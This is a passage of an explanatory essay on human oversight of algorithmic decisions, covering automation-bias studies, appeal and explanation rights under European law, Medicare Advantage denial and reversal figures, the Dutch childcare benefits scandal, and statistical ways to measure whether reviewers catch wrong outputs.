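Medical images have right answers, so researchers can count how often wrong advice leads to a wrong decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

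| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These dramatic figures combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones, because nobody read the images without advice. The AI's first suggestions were also all correct, which encouraged trust, but it was then wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

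*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a newer eye-tracking study that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The AI had marked nothing on these images, and readers apparently took that as reassurance.

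Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. However, the study had only nine readers, and each experience group contributed just 30 of these ratings.

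In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to AI. AI support can also improve overall results even when some of its advice is wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found a larger share of cancers with no more false alarms, although some of them were presumably misled in individual cases.

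### Child-welfare staff who corrected wrong scores

The best-known counterexample to Green's argument comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where county hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. For the highest-risk cases the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

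The county later discovered a technical fault. The software had been feeding some wrong inputs into the model, often a zero where a family had a history with public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to compare the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30 per cent if it was not. The social workers' later findings support these choices. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families in this range whose scores had been understated, and for 15 per cent of the rest.

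Staff were worse at spotting overstated scores, except at the very top of the scale. They sent for investigation 66 per cent of all reports labelled "mandatory", and 57 per cent of those given the label by mistake. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some correct overrides.

These staff had heard the caller's account, which was never an input to the model. They could also look up the family's correct records in the county's database, while the model was using false zeros. And they had made these decisions before the score existed, so they already knew how to read the records. The score came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a tidy summary of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have led staff to skip the records.

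The study shows that reviewers can catch errors when they have better information than the machine, not that they judge the same information better. Most of the wrong scores were close to the scores the model would have calculated from correct inputs. If the model was biased, even a correctly calculated score could have misled everybody. Green cited the study as an exception.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

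In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, so that they could combine results measured on different scales.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (*g* = 0.46).

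One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen layout for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

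Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read these studies, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

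This partly answers Green. The average experiment suggests that an official will do better with a new tool than without one, but an official using the tool may do worse than the tool alone.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *f* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of correct results is

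*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*, or

***f*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer fixes half of the AI's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs, a ratio of 10. With an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the ratio needs to exceed only 2.7, and she raises accuracy to about 83 per cent. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, it needs to exceed 19, and she lowers accuracy to about 93 per cent. She has not become any worse at her job. The better AI makes fewer errors for her to fix and offers more correct outputs for her to spoil. (The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed abuse case is much worse than a needless visit, overrides that prevent missed cases may be worth making even if they lower overall accuracy.)

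*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors had a similar difficulty. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

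People can sometimes improve on the results of an AI that outperforms them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded to a lawsuit. They did worse than the AI on every requirement when they worked without it, but better than the AI alone on most requirements when they had its help. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some. Dividing the task into separate requirements may have helped, because these are easier to check than an overall verdict.

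If a model is clearly better at a prediction, its deployer should ask reviewers to look for information the model could not have, such as a caller's tone or a missing payslip, instead of making the same prediction again. Green would go further and leave decisions that need little discretion largely to the algorithm, provided it has passed rigorous, public tests. But accuracy figures are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them, and a model that is better on average can still be worse for a particular group. Some decisions also involve more than prediction, such as those that weigh a family's interests against a child's safety.

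### What reduces over-reliance

The most encouraging results come from having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved decisions. One, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, found that this and similar ways of slowing people down reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) argues that many remedies depend on users' self-awareness. A reviewer who doesn't realise she lacks the expertise to judge a case will form a confident first opinion, and may use it to reject a correct output.

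A stricter version never shows reviewers the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers helped people on the 46 questions the AI had got right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this imbalance, but they also could not benefit directly when the AI was correct.

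Seeing a recommendation can also change how much evidence reviewers require without changing how well they perform. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say "yes" than those who did not, although both groups performed equally well overall. An employer that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would not notice this.

Explanations of AI outputs have had mixed results. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The update also did not establish that explanations help a person and an AI together beat a strong AI alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how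 the algorithm worked. In the JRC experiment, participants saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, and the discriminatory advice still influenced them.

Confidence scores, which are often recommended, also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. They are least useful when the model is confident but wrong, and these errors are the most dangerous.

Training has not removed the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. The warning in the JRC experiment did not make people less willing to follow the discriminatory AI either.

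De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends holding radiologists accountable for their decisions, though his experiment did not test this. Much depends on what people are held accountable for. In follow-up interviews, participants in the JRC's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

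The same participants asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and for guidance on when to override. Feedback could help reviewers learn an AI's weak spots, but it can also make them overcorrect. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when they know it is more accurate than they are. A short run of good results can have the opposite effect and make people trust the AI too much, as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study may have done. Feedback would therefore need to cover enough cases for reviewers to compare their own error rate with the AI's.

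### How far simulated tasks represent real work

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour and had no consequences for a real applicant or patient. Participants could not call anyone, open another file or ask a colleague. That could make reviewers look worse than they are, since outside information allowed Allegheny's staff to correct the scores.

Experiments can also make reviewers look better than they are at work. Participants know they are being watched, and they usually see errors much more often than they would on the job. A reviewer who finds a wrong output in every third case has more reason to stay alert than one who finds one a week. The size of an effect in the laboratory therefore poorly predicts its size in an office, even when the direction is right.

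Short experiments also cannot show how years of working with AI affect a reviewer's skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time. But if the decline is real, reviewers can lose the independent judgment that made them useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a related doubt about Allegheny, where staff had learned the job without a score. Nobody knows whether people who join after the tool arrives will be as good at noticing its errors.

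Green's alternative is attractive because results vary so much between tasks. He proposes that a government agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its particular form of human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. His proposal does not cover private employers, but the demand for evidence would suit them equally well. Public approval is a weaker safeguard if the public's only information is the agency's own report.

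## Notice, appeal and correction for people affected

The rejected applicant with the cheap microphone remembers what she said, which the hiring manager didn't know. If bad transcription pulled her score down to 67, just below the cut-off of 70 (the invented figures used earlier), she may be best placed to find the mistake. But first she has to learn that software scored her and get reasons she can act on. She then needs a way to give her side and a fresh review by someone who can change the result. If she was right, the employer still has to repair the harm and look for other applicants affected by the same problem.

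### Learning that software was involved

A job applicant is unlikely to challenge an automated score she has never heard of, and her rejection email may not mention it. The employer can still say that it told her, because the privacy policy she accepted before the interview included a sentence about automated tools.

Some employers leave out this notice in good faith. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 UK employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, many of them described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions won't tell candidates about these rights, because it thinks they don't apply.

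The ICO expects employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards are available. A reference to a supplier's privacy policy is not enough. This information is most useful in the rejection email, along with the name of someone to write to and a deadline.

### Reasons a person can act on

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the finding that she was not creditworthy.

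In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it considered that the company had explained enough. The company had added nothing since the ruling. The woman sued again, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after she first won.

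The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

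Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

If an employer tells the applicant, "You scored 67 and the cut-off was 70. The score came from a transcript of your answers, which we attach," she can compare the transcript with what she remembers saying. The employer could also truthfully tell her that she would have scored 72 if she had said more about teamwork. That explanation fits the Court's suggestion about different data, but it would lead her to work on her answers when the fault was in the transcript.

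### When a person formally made the decision

The table compares the main European rights. The UK's four safeguards come from *Article 22C Safeguards for automated decision-making*, and the wording of the AI Act's right comes from *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* on ai-act-law.eu.

| Right | What the person can get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement. If a law authorises the automated decision, that law must set the safeguards instead. |
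| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after the 2025 ruling | An explanation of how the system used her data to reach the result | Whether the result was right. The ruling concerns automated decisions only. |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A new review. It also excludes AI systems outside the high-risk uses in Annex III, and those for critical infrastructure. |

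The UK safeguards are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, points out.

Suppose the hiring manager reads the garbled transcript, considers the score along with the CV and rejects the applicant. The manager's involvement is probably meaningful, so the applicant loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22(3) or Article 22C. But the manager relied on the same bad transcript as the software, so the applicant needs an appeal just as much as if the software had decided alone.

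Article 86 partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even if the manager gave the case real thought. The applicant could learn what part the score played, but Article 86 wouldn't oblige the employer to reconsider. According to AlgoSoc, it also applies only where EU law doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed high-risk duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so applicants may not be able to use it before December 2027.

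The GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply even when a person signs the decision. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit score can count as the automated decision even if an employee of the lender signs the refusal. When a person does make the decision, a job applicant can still ask for the data the employer holds about her, have inaccurate data corrected, and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. Discrimination law also applies.

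An employer could avoid most of this legal uncertainty by offering the same appeal to everyone it rejects using a score, however much the manager contributed to the decision.

### Submitting facts and getting a fresh review

The applicant's best evidence is the recording, but if the appeal form only lets her pick a reason from a menu, she can't point to the minute where the transcript went wrong.

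Decision-makers can also overlook evidence they have already received. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a review by the US health department's inspector general, describes a patient whose insurer refused an injection costing about $3,674. The insurer asked for records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the doctor had already sent them with the request. It reversed the denial only after the inspector general asked for the file.

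The person who reviews the appeal should not be the manager who rejected her, and should listen to the recording before seeing the score. If the reviewer just runs the recording through the same software, the score will probably be 67 again. The reviewer also needs the power to invite her while the job is still open. In another of the inspector general's cases, a cancer patient won an appeal for a scan five weeks after the first request. A panel of doctors found that the original request had contained enough information to approve the scan.

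People who review appeals can face the same pressures as those who made the first decision, and a reviewer who works to the same targets is not reviewing the case independently. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about an earlier inquiry into three large insurers. Each insurer had insisted that people made all final denials, but the subcommittee had documented ways staff may have been pressured to follow machine recommendations.

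Outside review reduces this risk. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent body. The patient doesn't have to know that the body exists or fill in another form.

### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. The latest full figures, for 2024, come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

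- Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials.
- Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that people appealed.

These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved, so they show how an appeal system works on a large scale but don't measure how often AI is wrong. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI.

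KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate of 67 per cent, based on partial figures for 2025. This may not be a real fall, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and is weighted by enrolment. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so there is no appeal rate for 2025.

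The reversal rate is higher still for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of denials for these facilities, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials. They reversed 97 per cent of appealed denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict tool. This figure does not separate out the denials in which the tool played a part, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict.

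### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials and the insurer reverses 80 (invented figures). The reversal rate is 80 per cent, but nobody has looked again at the other 900 denials. If the appeals all came out right, the wrongly denied share is

(80 + wrong denials among the 900) / 1,000

The share is between 8 per cent (80/1,000), if none of the 900 was wrong, and 98 per cent (980/1,000), if all of them were. The same calculation with KFF's 2024 figures gives about 9 to 98 per cent.

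Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Patients with a strong case and a determined doctor may be more likely to appeal, in which case the other 900 denials contain a smaller share of mistakes than the appealed ones. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them will have been wrongly denied.

Appeals can also reach the wrong result. An insurer may reverse a denial to avoid an outside review, or because the doctor has sent a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested automatic independent review could lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine their denials more closely at the first appeal, which may help explain their high reversal rates.

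Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed cases would narrow the range considerably. Suppose independent doctors examine 200 of the 900 and find that 30 were wrong, or 15 per cent. Allowing for chance, the rate among all 900 is probably between about 10 and 20 per cent, or 90 to 180 people. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives 170 to 260 wrong denials in 1,000, or 17 to 26 per cent. Even a sample of 50 with eight mistakes would narrow the overall rate to roughly 15 to 35 per cent. The doctors should contact patients when a file looks incomplete, since an unappealed file lacks whatever the patient would have sent with an appeal.

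For a 2022 report, the inspector general drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. After excluding ineligible cases, coding experts and doctors estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet according to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed denials in 2019. Treating the reversal rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

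The 13 per cent is uncertain because some insurers had applied stricter medical criteria than Medicare's, and the inspector general could not always tell whether the government allowed this. Unlike the appeal figures, the review also showed that most wrongly denied patients got no correction within three months. Insurers had corrected denials accounting for only 3 of the 13 percentage points in that time, mostly after appeals. In the sample, they reversed every wrongful denial that somebody had appealed.

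### Repairing the harm: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A low reversal rate can be just as misleading. Thousands of Dutch parents appealed against orders to repay childcare benefit and lost. The Dutch tax authority pays this benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it ordered many parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It also treated many of them as fraudsters. The victims often had low incomes, and single parents and families with a migration background were heavily represented. Some lost their homes or jobs.

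Parents could object and go to court. But until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the tax authority's position that the law required full repayment even for a small fault. A parent could appear before a judge who had the formal power to overturn the decision and still lose, because the judge applied the same rule as the official. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts.

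The scandal was only partly the work of an algorithm. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. The data protection authority found that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no information about why an application had scored highly.

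But the model selected applications for checks and did not decide how much a parent had to repay. Some repayment demands were older than the model. In other cases, officials who suspected a childcare agency of fraud investigated all the families who used it. The rule requiring full repayment, which turned small faults into ruinous debts, came from people's reading of the law. There seems to be no reliable count of the victims the model selected, and removing it would not have helped parents it had not selected.

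In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensating 232 families caught up in one investigation, but the first payments did not come until December 2019. In December 2020, the month before it resigned over the scandal, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim.

A parent first goes through a short check to qualify for the €30,000. A fuller assessment then calculates what the tax authority wrongly took, plus compensation for financial loss and distress, and the parent receives the difference if the total is more than €30,000. Parents with larger losses, such as a house or a business, can make a further claim. The state also cancelled or paid off many of the parents' debts and later added payments for their children.

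The flat payment gave people money without requiring proof of every loss, which was sensible when many had lost their paperwork along with their homes. The individual assessments were much slower. Almost 70,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In early 2025, more than seven years after the Ombudsman's report, thousands were still waiting for a full assessment or a decision on further losses. An agency compensating a large group should therefore pay a basic sum quickly and keep the detailed calculation for people whose losses were clearly larger.

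### Finding other people with the same problem

The Dutch scheme depended largely on parents coming forward, although the tax authority had records of whom it had pursued. An organisation that finds a mistake on appeal should search its own records for other people affected by the same mistake, because most of them won't know to complain.

In one of the inspector general's cases, a US insurer refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider. Staff were supposed to check claims from providers with several tax numbers, but a programming error meant that the software never sent them these claims. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked about the case, and then found that it might have affected 163 other claims.

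In the hiring case, the appeal reviewer should record why the score was wrong as well as the new result. If the reviewer writes "transcript garbled by poor audio" rather than just "appeal upheld", the technician can search for every rejected applicant whose recording had similar audio quality, starting with those who scored just below 70. Someone then listens to those recordings, and the employer contacts the people it misjudged. The employer should also tell the provider, because other employers may be using the same transcription module.

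The search should cover more than the exact fault identified in the appeal. If the technician looks only for cheap microphones, she could miss applicants with good equipment whose accents caused the same kind of garbling. Checking a random sample of other rejected applicants would help her find out whether her search was too narrow.

A correction also has to last. In their letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had won an appeal to keep their nursing coverage and then received another notice ending it. An employer could create a similar problem by inviting the applicant this time but leaving the 67 on file, where it could count against her the next time she applies.

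The old decisions can also affect new ones through training data. If the employer later trains a model on its past choices, the data should not label the applicant as unsuitable. The employer should correct the records of all the applicants it finds in the search, because correcting only the records of people who appealed would leave the same errors in the others.

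## How to measure whether oversight works

To find out whether the managers in the hiring example catch wrong scores, someone has to compare their decisions with the right answers. The employer could check its data, compare groups, give the managers enough time and run a good appeals process, and still not know whether they catch those errors. Most organisations rely on weaker evidence because it is cheaper to produce.

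### Six grades of evidence

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest. A seeded error is a known wrong output that a tester places among real cases to see whether a reviewer catches it.

| Evidence | What it proves | How oversight could still be failing |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Somebody decided that managers may override scores | Managers have never read the policy |
| Training record | A manager attended a course, and perhaps passed a quiz | She follows the score anyway when she is busy |
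| Interviews and observation | How managers describe their work, and how they work in front of an observer | They read less carefully once the observer has left |
| Decision log | What the system recommended and what the manager decided | Nobody knows which recommendations were wrong |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors managers catch | Real errors are harder to spot, or managers recognise the tests |
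| Comparison of results with and without oversight | Whether people receive fewer wrong decisions | The result no longer holds after a change of software or staff |

Only the last row directly shows whether oversight is effective. A compliance checklist can often be completed from the first two.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A careful log is better evidence than a test full of absurd errors, and weaker kinds of evidence are often needed to explain a bad result. If managers miss 30 of 50 seeded errors, an interview may reveal that they never open the screen where the audio warning appears.

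### Traces of intervention in design, data and appeals

Designers and data teams make too few decisions for anyone to calculate a catch rate, so the best evidence that their oversight works is a plan that changed because somebody objected.

An outsider checking whether oversight works should look for evidence that it changed decisions. At the design stage, that could be an early specification that predicts cost, a later one that predicts illness, and the comparison that persuaded the team to switch. A data team might have rejected a dataset and bought a better one, or narrowed the system's use because no better one existed. If a test went badly, the outsider should find that the launch was delayed and that someone recorded the limit the system failed to meet. After a successful appeal, the outsider should look for corrections to a group of cases and letters to people who had never complained.

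These traces are more convincing than a policy because a company can write a policy in an afternoon but is unlikely to delay a launch by three months to impress an auditor. The dates matter too, because if the team changed the target before the data review reported a problem, the review did not cause the change. Michigan's paused sepsis alerts would pass this check, since nurses complained before the pause, and so would Amsterdam's cancelled pilot.

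If oversight left no trace on a system's design, the result is harder to interpret, because a good design may not have needed changing. But if an organisation has launched ten systems without changing, delaying or dropping any of them, either it was lucky or it did not review them carefully.

### Why an override rate misleads

For individual decisions, the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, is the easiest figure to get from a log. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A finds most of the wrong ones. Reviewer B overrides 50 outputs at random, so B's figures are averages.

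| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 2.5 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 | 47.5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong results after review | 20 | 95 |

In this example, each override either corrects an error or creates one. Both reviewers start with 50 errors and override 50 outputs. Reviewer A misses 10 errors and creates 10, which leaves 20, or 30 fewer than before the review. Reviewer B misses 47.5 and creates 47.5, which leaves 95, or 45 more than before. A manager who looked only at the override rate would think the reviewers were equally good.

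If a reviewer makes *m* overrides and *k* of them are right, the number of errors falls by *k* − (*m* − *k*), or 2*k* − *m*. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

An independent expert can find out whether a reviewer does more good than harm by rechecking only the 50 outputs she changed, because the ones she accepted would have been the same without her. The expert should not know which answers came from the system and which from the reviewer. The log must contain both answers, as the non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends. In *Human review*, the UK's ICO expects organisations to log overrides together with the reviewer's reasons, which would help the expert understand a disagreement.

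To estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, the expert also needs to check a random sample of the outputs the reviewer accepted, since rechecking the overrides doesn't show this. Reviewer A accepted 950 outputs, of which 10 were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about two errors. Allowing for chance, finding two errors would be compatible with about 3 to 34 missed errors among the 950.

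Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. A fall from 5 to 2 per cent could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading. A rate of zero is more informative, because a reviewer who never changes anything has not corrected any errors, even if she has the authority to do so under the policy.

### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating the search for wrong outputs as a signal detection task. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise, and in a review the signal is a wrong output. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error).

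Two rates are needed to calculate sensitivity. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she overrides. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 40/50, or 80 per cent, and a false-alarm rate of 10/950, or about 1.05 per cent. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is

***d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)**

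The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Proportions below half give negative values. For reviewer A,

*d′* ≈ 0.84 − (−2.31) = 3.15

Reviewer B overrides 5 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones. The two terms therefore cancel and *d′* is zero, which means B cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones.

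Response bias has its own measure, the criterion:

***c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]**

A positive *c* means that the reviewer wants strong evidence before she overrides. Reviewer A's is about 0.73. When errors are rare, even a perceptive reviewer can make results worse by overriding too readily. Suppose reviewer C is exactly as sensitive as A but has a *c* of zero. She would catch about 47 of the 50 errors but overturn about 55 correct outputs, leaving about 58 wrong results, more than the system produced alone.

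*d′* measures how well a reviewer can spot errors, but a deployer still has to count missed errors and wrong overrides to see whether her reviews help. The deployer also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Reviewer C misses seven fewer errors than A but wrongly overrides about 45 more correct outputs. She is the better choice if a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a wrong override, which could be true when a missed error leaves a cancer untreated.

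*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI at work, warns that scoring only hits, the errors reviewers catch, rewards suspicion, because a reviewer who overrode everything would score 100 per cent. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that reviewers can also raise false alarms. Because *z*(100%) is infinite, it also gives the usual correction, which is to add a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors in the test. A score of 50 out of 50 then becomes 50.5/51, or 99 per cent. False alarms are adjusted in the same way.

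A generally suspicious reviewer can also catch an error by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, recorded whether the model had named the rule that the recommendation actually broke. An employer could run a similar check by asking its managers to explain their decisions in one sentence. If a manager rejects a score because the applicant "seemed nervous", but the actual problem was a garbled transcript, she has not found the error.

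### How precise a test with 50 errors is

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, her hit rate in the test is 80 per cent, but she might have done better or worse with another 50. The Wilson interval gives a range for her underlying hit rate. With an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, and *k* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

(*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

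With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, this comes to (0.838 ± 0.117)/1.077, or about 67 to 89 per cent. The reviewer may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. With 160 catches out of 200, the range would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent.

This matters most when an organisation compares two results. If the same reviewer catches 34 of 50 after a software update, the drop from 40 could easily be due to chance. Splitting the test between people increases the uncertainty about each person. If ten managers each see five seeded errors and one of them catches four, the range for her catch rate is about 38 to 96 per cent, which is too wide to show whether she needs more training. The organisation can learn something about the team from a test of that size, but very little about any one manager.

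### Running a seeded-error test safely

The best source of test errors is the system's own past mistakes, including those found through appeals and random checks. Invented errors tend to be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models found the errors too easily for the test to be useful. To make the errors realistic, the researchers also had to delete text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the main measure was calculated. A benefits agency could similarly remove a payslip from a file instead of entering an absurd income.

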